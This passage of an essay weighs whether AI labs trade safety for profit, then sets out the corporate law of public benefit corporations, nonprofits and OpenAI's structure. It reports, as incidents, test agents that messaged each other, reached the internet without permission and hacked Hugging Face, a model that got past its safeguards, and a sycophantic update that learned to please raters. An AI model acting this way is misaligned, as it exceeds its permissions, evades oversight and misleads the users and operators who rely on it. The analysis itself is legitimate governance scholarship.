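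This is close to the case of the executive and the odd results. OpenAI knew about the testers' unease, and no public harm had forced it to act. It is less clear that OpenAI had much to lose by waiting, since it had already made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in a year and expected this one to be fairly subtle. An honest manager might also trust measurements more than a vague feeling.

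The choice of measurements is more troubling. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it uses the same kind of rating to judge new models in trials. A model that had learned to please people would do well in such a trial because of the same trait that made it risky. This could happen even if everyone read the results correctly, just as a drug trial's sponsor can get a favourable result from sound methods by comparing the drug with a weak alternative. User approval is also close to what OpenAI sells, so a commercial preference could have influenced the decision through the choice of measure.

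### Less time for testing

Also in April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its newest models, down from months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Shorter tests bring in revenue sooner, and managers know when they are shortening them, so this looks like a real conflict between safety and money. But the length of a test is a poor measure of its quality, since software can do in an hour what once took a team a week. The report would be stronger evidence of distorted safety judgement if a longer test would have caught a danger that emerged after launch.

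A year earlier, two leaders of OpenAI's safety work had resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", Time reported. He soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, but he had seen OpenAI's decisions from the inside. Altman also acknowledged the criticism and said the company had a lot more to do. Both facts make Leike's complaint more credible than most complaints from departing employees, but it doesn't identify a launch that OpenAI should have delayed or show what the people who approved it believed.

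### The alert of 27 June

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's staff had noticed suspicious activity weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Together with CyberScoop's *OpenAI* and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it gives this sequence of decisions:

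| Date in 2026 | What staff had noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | One team saw this, but leaders handling the July incident did not grasp its significance |
| 27 June | A security alert about agents moving through the network | On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | The failure of an internal software service that the agents had misused | Took the service offline, removed exposed credentials and began repairs |
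| 7 July | No wider problem that leaders had recognised | Resumed the evaluations |
| 19–20 July | Another alert, then evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face | Began stopping the evaluations and investigated |

The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The simpler explanation for this message is that OpenAI didn't yet know its agents were responsible, though a company hiding that fact could have sent the same message.

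The decisions of 27 June and 7 July were serious mistakes, but the link to profit is indirect. Most of the attack came from agents running on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so stopping would not have delayed a launch of that model. It might have delayed other launches, because OpenAI uses these evaluations to choose safeguards for its products. The leaders who handled the July failure also did not have all the information. Similarly, some Boeing staff knew about the ten-second test result, but the regulator did not.

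The on-call staff had an alert about odd activity on OpenAI's own network. To judge their decision fairly, one would need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

On 27 June, anyone who wanted to stop the work seems to have had to justify stopping. OpenAI has since changed this. According to CyberScoop, staff will now receive an alert within 30 minutes of a problem, and the work will pause automatically if nobody resolves it. Such a rule would have been useful before July. OpenAI may not have had one because it preferred to move quickly. It may also have lacked experience, since it describes the attack as the first known case of its kind.

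According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the attorney general blames the hack on a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, while OpenAI says every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem. Anthropic and Meta later said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests, which makes a fault unique to OpenAI less likely. Commercial pressure could still be a cause, since all three companies face it.

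### Were OpenAI's pauses costly?

After the attack, OpenAI delayed training runs for its most advanced models and the release of Astra, its new flagship. It paused training again in September, after another model got past its safeguards. OpenAI lost time during these pauses while rivals kept working. But even a company with no concern for outsiders would have had good reasons to stop and repair its defences. The attack had hit another company, and by late August Alabama had issued a subpoena and 15 state attorneys general had demanded more information. The agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

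The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of caution. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI called off the update's planned October release in late September because the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. Saachi Jain, who works on safety systems at OpenAI, said the model had got worse in two areas, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】OpenAI因安全隱患取消發布最新AI模型* (2026). OpenAI accepted a delay, and nobody has reported that this model harmed the public.

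The delay seems to have been fairly short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about two and a half to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have come out. The scrapped model was an update, so OpenAI still had an earlier Astra to sell. Investors did not appear to lose interest either. The company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion when GPT-6.2 came out, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It might have raised money on better terms without the delay, so the valuation gives only a rough idea of the cost.

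GPT-6.1's faults would also have bothered customers. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at staying within its authority or at telling users what work it had done. OpenAI promoted GPT-6.2 partly by saying that the documents and spreadsheets it produced followed users' directions more closely. The decision may therefore show that this kind of safety is profitable, as Amodei argues, rather than that OpenAI gave up profit for safety.

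In Hindustan Times' *When AI companies sell models and fear, read between the lines*, John Thickstun of Cornell University offers a more cynical explanation of OpenAI's warnings. He regards the Hugging Face story as primarily public relations, which presents the technology as dangerous to imply that it is powerful and deserves investment and privileged treatment from regulators. This explains OpenAI's statements better than its actions. A company gives up little by making frightening statements, whereas cancelling a release gives customers time to try a rival's model. Hugging Face had also announced the breach before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, so OpenAI did not choose when the story became public.

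OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after GPT-6.2 came out, describes the pauses and the cancelled release as deliberate pacing. The company says that its new requirements slow releases and that, for now, it should train frontier models without live internet access. A lasting restriction on training may cost more than a pause. Its value as evidence will depend on whether OpenAI keeps it if a competitor gains an advantage by training models online.

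### Anthropic and Meta under the same test

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos after internal tests had shown the danger but before any known attack using the model. This delayed general sales of a model of that class for about two months, although selected partners could use Mythos in the meantime. On timing, this is better evidence than OpenAI's pauses. Its main weakness, as Gadinis noted, is that Anthropic's leaders felt they were ahead. A sincere leader in the 2013 race model could act the same way, but the decision doesn't show what Anthropic would have done with a rival a week behind. Thickstun's argument also applies, because calling a model too dangerous for general release is good advertising for its abilities.

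In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks. It had already disclosed that its own models had hacked outside systems. This caution deserves about as much credit as OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face attack. Both companies stopped activities that had already gone wrong, and both risked lawsuits and lost trust if they continued.

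Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War (the Pentagon) over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance is the hardest case to explain by profit. OpenAI's 2025 Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, according to *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата*, the Bulgarian version of a Bloomberg column by Mukunda. A contract of that size would be about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Designation as a supply chain risk could cost the company far more if it drives away businesses that supply the government.

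Anthropic may have expected its stand to please staff and other customers, but that would have been a risky way to seek their approval. Its refusal was also limited. Mukunda notes reports that the US used Anthropic's systems in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The dispute therefore shows that Anthropic would accept a loss to keep certain limits on how customers use its models. It is weaker evidence about whether the company would give its safety team another month, because the two decisions involve different risks and probably different people.

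Meta has no special structure to protect a public mission, but it says it has put safety first at least once. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cited the delay while implying that the industry did not need to slow down together. Because the example helped his argument, there is reason to want evidence beyond his word. Products also often ship late for ordinary technical reasons. To count the delay as a sacrifice, an outsider would need to know whether Muse was otherwise ready and what Meta lost by waiting.

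### Does the corporate structure make a difference?

Companies with structures designed to protect a mission should behave differently from companies without them if those structures work. In a study published by the AI Now Institute in November 2026, law professor Lévesque looked for such a difference by comparing the conduct of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. She concluded that financial interest prevailed under all of their structures.

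She attributes this mainly to the cost of training and running AI systems, which forces developers to keep raising money. Anthropic, for example, made an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026 on revenue of $33.2 billion. In *Coming Soon*, a summary of the study, Lévesque (2026) predicts that listing on the stock market will weaken the incentive to put the mission first but also give activist shareholders new ways to press for the mission.

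Three companies are too few to isolate the effect of a legal structure. All three compete for the same customers and scarce computers, and each either has investors or belongs to a company that does. They could behave alike because structures have no effect, or because competition is strong enough to hide a modest one. Suppose one structure leads a company to choose safety over revenue in half of all conflicts between them, and another leads a company to do so in 30%. If each company faces ten independent conflicts, there is about a one in four chance that the company with the better structure will choose safety no more often than the other.

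The companies also chose their own structures. If the founders who cared most about safety adopted the strongest protections, their companies should have looked more cautious even if the protections did nothing. Finding no difference would then strengthen Lévesque's case. But founders may have adopted strong protections because they expected strong financial pressure. Google had a profitable advertising business to pay for its AI research, while OpenAI and Anthropic needed outside investors. Under that pressure, a protective structure might have prevented worse decisions without making the company look more cautious than Google.

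The result also depends on how the researcher classifies each decision. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 could count as a victory for safety or as the withdrawal of a product that customers would have disliked. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon looks like an exception to her finding, although one could argue that the refusal served the company's reputation and therefore its long-term profits. But if every costly refusal counts as long-term self-interest, no decision could count against her finding.

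There is much better evidence for Lévesque's more modest conclusion that structure alone does not make a company follow its mission. OpenAI's nonprofit did not prevent the company from making the mistakes of releasing the GPT-4o update and resuming the evaluations on 7 July. If Zuckerberg's account is accurate, Meta's delay also shows that a company can be cautious without such a structure.

### Which charge fits the record?

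The public record contains little evidence for the most serious charge, that executives knowingly traded safety for money. In the GPT-4o case, they knew that some testers were uneasy, but OpenAI's account contains no sign that they privately thought the update was dangerous. In the Hugging Face case, the leaders don't seem to have understood what was happening. Internal messages could change this assessment, and Axios reports that several state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its documents.

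Sincere bias is a better explanation. OpenAI launched when users approved but testers had doubts, let an evaluation continue after an alert, and resumed it after a partial repair. Each time, it erred towards carrying on. But an unbiased company's public record would probably look similar, because reckless decisions cause incidents and needless delays usually don't. If a company wrongly launched five models and wrongly delayed five others, outsiders would probably hear much more about the launches. The record therefore makes bias plausible, but it doesn't show that OpenAI errs towards speed more often than towards caution, or that money is the reason.

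The claim that AI companies lose their cautious staff is based mostly on a few resignations. Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic may have made OpenAI less cautious and Anthropic more so. Without data on who leaves and who gets promoted, his case can't show whether the industry as a whole is becoming more or less cautious.

The evidence for institutional drift is mixed. Lévesque is right that these companies depend heavily on investors, which could slowly turn them away from their purposes, but OpenAI's recent conduct does not look like a steady decline. In 2025 it used deception tests mainly to track progress and seldom to block a launch. In 2026 a model's failures on honesty helped stop a release. That is an improvement, though it came only after the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

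## What makes a mission commitment legally binding?

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI adopted stricter rules for testing its models. It could relax them when a rival pulls ahead, unless somebody has a legal right to stop it. A commitment binds a company only if such a person exists and can go to court. How much protection it then gives depends on six questions:

1. Who owes the duty?
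2. What exactly does it require?
3. Who has standing, the legal right to bring a claim?
4. What can a court order?
5. Who can change the commitment, and by what vote?
6. Who can see whether the company is keeping it?

Even a promise in a company's charter, the founding document that it files with the state, can do badly on this list. Suppose an AI company's charter requires it to "test every model thoroughly before release, for the benefit of humanity". The company clearly has this duty, and its directors must make sure it complies. But "thoroughly" does not specify whether the safety team must get another month to investigate odd results. The general public cannot sue to enforce the duty, and the stockholders who can may be keen to launch. By the time a judge hears the case, customers will probably be using the model. If the founders control the board and most of the votes, they can delete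 the requirement as soon as complying becomes expensive. Also, only the company's staff have seen the odd results.

A better clause would forbid the company from releasing any model until an outside evaluator had certified that every test result had been explained. A named public official would receive the test reports, could ask a court to halt a release, and would have to consent to any change in the clause. The evaluator would still have to decide what counts as an explanation. But an executive who refused the month's delay would clearly be breaking the rule, and someone outside the company would find out before the launch. A company is more likely to accept terms like these in a contract or a legal settlement than to write them into its charter.

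### Conventional corporations may choose safety

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, is a conventional corporation. People often cite *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company*, a 1919 Michigan Supreme Court decision, to argue that the law obliges such companies to maximise profit. Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends despite a large surplus. He wanted to expand production and cut prices, and he said openly that he meant to spread the benefits of the industry widely. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the shares and had started a rival car company, sued. The court held that a business corporation exists primarily for its stockholders' profit, and ordered a dividend of about $19 million. But the judges let Ford build his new plant, saying that they were not business experts.

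Delaware's specialist business court, the Court of Chancery, ruled similarly in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster controlled craigslist, a classified advertising site, and feared that eBay, which owned 28% of it, would one day turn a mostly free community service into a money-making one. They adopted a defence designed to stop eBay from increasing its stake. The court struck it down, holding that directors of a for-profit company cannot defend a policy that openly aims not to increase the company's value for its stockholders. However, the court did not order craigslist to charge for its free listings.

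Ford and the craigslist directors both got into trouble by disclaiming profit as their aim. Directors who can give a business reason for a decision rarely lose. Under the business judgement rule, courts presume that directors who inform themselves, act in good faith and have no personal interest in a decision are serving the company, and a stockholder who can't rebut this presumption almost always loses. In 1968, for example, an Illinois court dismissed a suit against the directors of the Chicago Cubs, a baseball team that was losing money, over their refusal to install lights for night games. The majority owner thought baseball was a daytime sport and worried about the effect on the neighbourhood.

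A conventional board could therefore give the safety team the month it asked for and justify the decision by citing the cost of an accident or the value of a good reputation. The same rule would protect the board if it refused. Alphabet's directors are free to choose safety in nearly all their decisions, but corporate law gives neither stockholders nor anyone else the power to make them do so.

As a partial exception, Delaware directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor risks central to the business. In 2021 the Court of Chancery allowed Boeing's stockholders to pursue a claim that the directors had failed to oversee aircraft safety before the two 737 MAX crashes, and the case settled for $237.5 million. The claim concerned the company's losses, and the money went to Boeing rather than to the families of the dead. The claim also depended on the board having no proper system for receiving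 safety information. A board that receives regular reports from its safety team, reads them and launches anyway would normally have met the duty to monitor.

### What the public benefit corporation adds

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (sections 361 to 368 of the state's corporation law) sets the rules for Delaware PBCs, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Section 362 requires the charter to name at least one specific public benefit, which means a positive effect, or a reduction in negative effects, on people or interests other than the stockholders. Reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe would qualify, but so would many other aims. The insurer Lemonade, for instance, describes its mission as selling insurance with charitable giving as a core feature, according to *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*, a Reuters explainer published by CNA.

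Under section 365(a), the central duty of a PBC's directors is to balance stockholders' returns, the interests of those affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit. Unlike directors of a conventional corporation, they may not simply ignore the hospital patients whom a misused model could harm. But the section sets no weights for these interests, so directors could arguably meet the duty whether they count a dollar of harm to strangers as ten cents or as a full dollar. A company's charter can be more specific. CNA reports that OpenAI's charter requires its board to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' interests, on safety and security issues.

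Section 365(b) then protects directors from most challenges through what lawyers call a safe harbour. On any decision that involves the balance, a director who was informed and disinterested is legally presumed to have met her duties to the company and its stockholders, unless the decision was one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

Delaware's test for a "disinterested" director is looser than a reader of medical ethics would expect. Under section 365(c), owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in balancing decisions, unless it would do so in a conventional corporation. Share ownership by directors is generally considered good in conventional company law, because they gain and lose along with the other stockholders. But a PBC director has to weigh stockholders' returns against harm to everyone else, and a large holding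 gives her a strong personal interest in one side. A director with $20 billion in shares who decides on the month's delay has a severe conflict on Thompson's definition, but is normally disinterested under Delaware law.

Section 366 requires the company to give its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it is doing. In it the board sets out its objectives for promoting the public benefit, the standards by which it measures progress, the facts about that progress, and its assessment of its own success. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or have it audited, although its charter or bylaws can require publication and outside certification. Greg Curtis, who runs the Holdfast Collective, the nonprofit that owns most of the clothing company Patagonia, complained to Latsonas about this freedom to "self-report". An AI developer could make it an objective to publish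 more safety research, meet that objective, and never mention the odd results.

### Who can sue a PBC?

In an ordinary Delaware corporation, a stockholder with a single share can sue on the company's behalf. Open Casebook notes that PBC stockholders need a minimum stake, which section 367 sets at 2% of the outstanding shares for any suit to enforce the balancing duty. Several stockholders can combine their holdings to reach it. In a private company worth $1 billion, they would need shares worth about $20 million. In November 2026, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which would make a 2% stake worth $25 billion. Microsoft, with roughly 27%, could meet the threshold alone, but worried employees would need to pool very large holdings.

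Suing requires a much smaller stake once a company lists on a national stock exchange. Plaintiffs then need either 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. The $2 million figure applies to every listed company worth more than $100 million. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, investors expected Anthropic to be worth $1.5 trillion when it listed. Two per cent of that is $30 billion, but a plaintiff needs only $2 million in shares, or about 24,000 at the offer price of $83. Going public exposed Anthropic to more pressure from investors, and it also gave thousands of them a right to sue over its mission that few had before.

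Members of the public have no such right. Under Section 365(b), the public benefit provisions give directors no duty to anyone on the grounds that the person has an interest in the benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Under Section 367, only stockholders can sue over the balance. A patient whose hospital shut down after a criminal misused a model might still sue the developer for negligence, but she could not argue that its directors had failed to balance her interests.

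The reason for not letting her sue is that nearly everyone has some interest in how an advanced AI model behaves, and those interests conflict. If anyone affected could sue, people who feared the model would ask a court to delay it, while people waiting for a medical use of it would ask the same court to speed it up. But it is odd that only investors can enforce a duty that exists partly for the sake of strangers.

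A campaign group could get around this by buying about $2 million of Anthropic shares, which would give it the right to sue the company. It could sell the shares afterwards. It would have to buy them before the disputed decision, since section 327 requires anyone suing on a company's behalf to have owned stock at the time.

Latsonas thinks that Delaware's attorney general could also sue a PBC that abandoned its purpose. This looks doubtful for the balancing duty, because section 367 requires the plaintiffs in any type of action over that duty to own shares. The attorney general can ask a court to revoke the charter of any Delaware corporation that abuses its powers, but that would be a drastic remedy if the company had only skipped a few weeks of testing.

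### Thirteen years to the first case

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. No court there ruled directly on the duties of PBC directors until 29 July 2026, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, by Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco. Simmerman helped design Anthropic's governance. The lack of cases affected companies' decisions, and CNA reports that the online marketplace Etsy gave legal uncertainty as one reason for not becoming a PBC in 2017.

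The case, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students in the United States. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026) gives the fullest account. MPower was running short of the $17 million in cash that its debt agreements required it to hold, at a minimum, by the end of January 2025. Two funds that already owned about a quarter of its stock offered a loan on terms that could raise their stake to about 85%. They could convert their debt into shares at $2.25 each, whereas investors in 2021 had paid $15.50. Holders of more than half the stock demanded a vote, and the chief executive and the company's lawyers recommended one. A committee of three independent directors approved the deal without a vote, and stockholders with roughly 30% sued.

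They relied partly on a rule from a 1986 case called *Revlon*, under which directors who sell control of a company must seek the best price reasonably available. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that PBC directors have no such duty, because it would contradict their duty to balance. Gadinis told the Associated Press that Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner for a public forum. If an AI company were a PBC, its board could turn down a similar offer from a careless rival.

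Cook dismissed the suit under the safe harbour. The stockholders had to plead facts suggesting that the directors fell outside it, but they had conceded that the committee was disinterested. They challenged how well informed the committee was only on the search for a better price, and Cook suggested that they would have needed to show that it unreasonably failed to look into all three of the interests in the balance. A decision fails the test of "ordinary, sound judgment" only if it amounts to waste, which Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) describes as receiving essentially nothing in exchange. MPower had received money that it badly needed, so the decision was not waste.

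A stockholder suing over the refused month would face the same obstacles. Executives usually make such decisions, so she would first have to connect the refusal to the board, which owes the duty under section 365. If the directors heard the safety team out, they were probably informed. Owning shares doesn't make them interested in the decision, and a launch that brings in a billion dollars is not waste, however dangerous the model is. Her best argument would be that the directors never asked about the danger. To support it, she could use section 220 of the corporation law, which lets stockholders inspect certain company records, and look for a year of board minutes that never mention the odd results. Gibson Dunn reports that the MPower plaintiffs had not tried this, and that the court pointed it out twice.

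Even a stockholder who won might get little. A court could order the board to reconsider or halt a release that had not yet happened. Damages are less likely, because many Delaware charters, including MPower's, excuse directors from paying damages for merely careless decisions. Those clauses cannot excuse bad faith or disloyalty, but under section 365(c) a failure to balance counts as neither unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter says otherwise. A company that wanted its directors to be liable for neglecting the mission could add a sentence to its charter saying that such a failure does count.

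Parts of the ruling may not last. Gibson Dunn warns against reading too much into a case in which the plaintiffs conceded so much, and Cook left open whether courts should examine the sale of a PBC more strictly than a PBC's other decisions. Wachtell Lipton (2026), another law firm, says that becoming a PBC is "not a free pass" and advises directors to keep a clear record of the interests they considered. This sensible advice should make boards discuss safety more often, but it will also help a board show that it considered safety even if it gave safety almost no weight.

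The MPower plaintiffs wanted a better deal for stockholders, not for students, so the ruling shows how hard it is to sue PBC directors for giving up money. It is still unclear what a plaintiff would have to prove to show that directors had given up the mission.

### How easily can a company drop the status?

Delaware once required a conventional corporation to get the approval of two-thirds of its voting stock to become a public benefit corporation (PBC), under the Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019). A PBC also needed a supermajority to become conventional again. The legislature removed both requirements in 2020. A PBC can now drop its status like any other part of its charter, if the board proposes it and holders of a majority of the voting stock agree. The repeal also made it easier to become a PBC, as the software company Veeva did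 in 2021. A company can still write a higher threshold into its charter, so anyone judging how firmly a PBC has committed itself can check its charter for one.

Musk's AI company, xAI, shows how quietly a company can give up benefit corporation status. It incorporated in Nevada as a benefit corporation in 2023, with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment". The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* explains that Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment and a published report, which is stricter than Delaware's rule. xAI gave up the status in May 2024, while Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI, which he had accused of abandoning its nonprofit commitments. The public learned of the change a year later, when CNBC found it in the state's records, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public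 Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. Even after that, BasisPoint Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End*, which attacks AI companies for hiding behind the form, named xAI as an example of a PBC.

xAI's decision to remove the status is hard to interpret. The company would have had little reason to remove it if nothing about it were a burden, so perhaps the reports or the risk of lawsuits were. But the status can't bind a company for long if the company can remove it without anyone noticing for a year.

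### Nonprofits and charitable trusts

In *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann called the ban on distributing a nonprofit's profits the "nondistribution constraint". A nonprofit may still make a profit and pay reasonable salaries. Hansmann argued that customers and donors value the constraint when they can't check what they are paying for. Someone who pays a charity to feed people abroad will never see the meals. An owner entitled to the profits could send fewer meals and keep the difference, but a nonprofit's manager has less to gain from doing so.

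Safety testing fits this description well, since outsiders can't see whether a developer spent an extra month investigating odd results. If the company has no owners, nobody receives a larger dividend when it skips that work. But the constraint doesn't remove ambition or the fear of a worse rival. It also makes raising money much harder, because a nonprofit cannot sell shares. OpenAI gave this as its reason for creating a for-profit arm in 2019.

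The law of charitable trusts adds a second restriction. Assets given for a charitable purpose must serve that purpose, even if every director would now prefer another. The directors can usually amend the charter for the future, but the assets they already hold must still serve the original purpose. A court can change that purpose, but generally only when it has become impossible or wholly impractical. Section 363 of Delaware's corporation law blocks one way around this restriction by forbidding a nonprofit to merge with a PBC.

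Donors and intended beneficiaries usually can't enforce any of this, as Latsonas explains, so enforcement falls mainly to state attorneys general. They can ask a court to block a sale, recover misused assets or remove directors. The charitable trust that controlled the Hershey chocolate company supports a school for poor children in Pennsylvania. In 2002, its trustees tried to sell the company because they wanted less of the trust's wealth in one business. The state's attorney general, who was running for governor, persuaded a court to block the sale, and the trustees gave up. In a 2008 study, Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated that blocking the sale cost the trust about $850 million. An attorney general can evidently stop a very large deal, but an elected official may do so more to protect local jobs than to protect the charity's purpose.

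Attorneys general have far less influence over ordinary decisions. Courts generally defer to the business judgement of nonprofit directors too, so a nonprofit laboratory that refused the month would be hard to sue. Charitable law is best at preventing visible changes, such as a sale or a conversion, which is why attorneys general had so much leverage when OpenAI restructured in 2025 and could get promises from it.

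### Is the PBC only a label?

Critics say that the PBC does little except improve a company's image. BasisPoint Insight calls it "ethics-washing" that gives AI companies an appearance of accountability and helps them avoid stricter regulation. Curtis, whose employer is connected to one of the most admired PBCs, told Latsonas that the form can become "greenwashing" while business goes on as usual. Much in the statute supports this criticism. The company chooses its own measures of success, the people it might hurt can't sue, and the safe harbour covers almost any decision that a board has discussed.

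Defenders reply that the PBC form is mainly meant to protect directors who already want to put the mission first. If craigslist had been a PBC, Newmark and Buckmaster could have defended their aims much more openly, and a PBC's board could turn down a rich but careless buyer without pretending to do so for the stockholders. This protection is useful, but less so than it may seem, because the business judgement rule already protects directors of conventional companies who choose caution in day-to-day decisions. The PBC form also does nothing to restrain directors who prefer profit. Its value therefore depends heavily on who appoints the directors, which is why OpenAI gives that power to a foundation and Anthropic gives it to a trust.

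There is little evidence of how PBCs behave. In 2015, the legal scholar J. Haskell Murray found that fewer than one in ten benefit corporations in states that required public reports had produced them. Most were small, young companies that may not have known about the rule, so this is better evidence of weak enforcement than of bad faith. In a 2021 study, Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Steven Davidoff Solomon found that ordinary profit-seeking venture capital firms were investing in PBCs at a substantial rate. These investors may expect a mission to attract customers and staff, or they may expect it to cost them nothing. Neither study measured whether becoming a PBC makes a company safer.

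Research on companies owned by foundations covers bigger and older businesses, many of them Danish. Steen Thomsen and colleagues found in 2018 that such companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than others. This fits the idea that owners who will never sell can be patient. But founders with stable businesses may be more likely to leave them to a foundation, which could also explain these findings. Hansmann and Thomsen later found that foundation-owned companies performed better financially when the foundation kept more distance from their management. Patience is useful to a safety team asking for a month's delay, but none of these studies measured safety.

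The drug maker Novo Nordisk is the best-known example of a company controlled by a foundation. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28% of its shares and 77% of the votes, so no outside investor can take control. Even so, Britain's drug industry association suspended the company for two years in 2023, after the industry's regulator found that training it had sponsored for health professionals was disguised promotion of a weight-loss drug. In 2025, with sales growth slowing and the share price far down, the foundation pushed out the chairman and the other independent directors because it wanted faster change. It used its power over the board to try to restore the company's commercial position. The foundation has a financial stake in that position because its grants depend on the company's profits.

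By default, the three legal forms answer the six questions as follows, though a company's charter and contracts can add stronger duties.

| Question | Conventional corporation | Delaware PBC | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty? | The directors | The directors | The directors or trustees |
| What does it require? | Loyalty and care towards the company and its stockholders; safety is mostly optional | A balance of returns, affected interests and the public benefit, with no fixed weights | Use of assets for the charitable purpose, and no distribution of profits |
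| Who can sue? | Any stockholder | Stockholders with 2%, or with $2 million of shares if that is less and the company is listed | Mainly the state attorney general |
| What can a court order? | A halt to a decision, or damages unless the charter excludes them | The same, but the safe harbour defeats most claims | A halt to a sale, the return of assets or the removal of directors |
| Who can change it? | The board and a majority of the voting stock can amend the charter | The board and a majority of the voting stock can drop PBC status | The directors for future assets; usually only a court for existing ones |
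| Who can see whether the company complies? | Stockholders, through financial reports and some company records | The same, plus the board's assessment of itself every two years | The attorney general, and the public through yearly tax filings |

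## What binds OpenAI to its mission?

OpenAI combines two of these legal forms. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls a Delaware PBC that builds and sells the models. Since October 2025, agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware have added duties that neither form imposes by default. This arrangement replaced an older structure that, on paper, gave the nonprofit more power.

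### The charity and its capped-profit company

OpenAI incorporated in Delaware in 2015 as a nonprofit with no owners, so its assets had to serve its charitable purpose. In 2019 it created a company beneath the nonprofit that could take investors' money but capped their profits. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

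According to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, OpenAI's nonprofit directly managed its for-profit company, and the nonprofit's mission came before profit in every decision. The nonprofit also reserved the right to govern any artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI.

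### Five days in November 2023

The nonprofit's directors used their legal power to dismiss Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Investors had no vote on the board, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat. But Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them were loyal to Altman, but they also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for staff to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Within five days OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

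The directors gave way because a laboratory without researchers could hardly have pursued its mission. No court or regulator overruled them. The consumer group Public Citizen argues in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI has clearly functioned as a for-profit corporation since November 2023 at the latest.

The episode is weaker evidence about safety decisions. OpenAI reported in March 2024 that the law firm WilmerHale had reviewed the dismissal and attributed it to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety. Staff who would never let the board remove their chief executive might accept its decision to delay a release by a month. Still, directors who remember 2023 have a reason to avoid any decision that could make the staff leave.

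### How two states changed the conversion

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation that would run its own affairs, while the nonprofit did charitable work in areas such as health care and education. OpenAI argued that investors supplying so much capital needed conventional shares. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already begun a review, which she coordinated with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits them both with prompting OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control.

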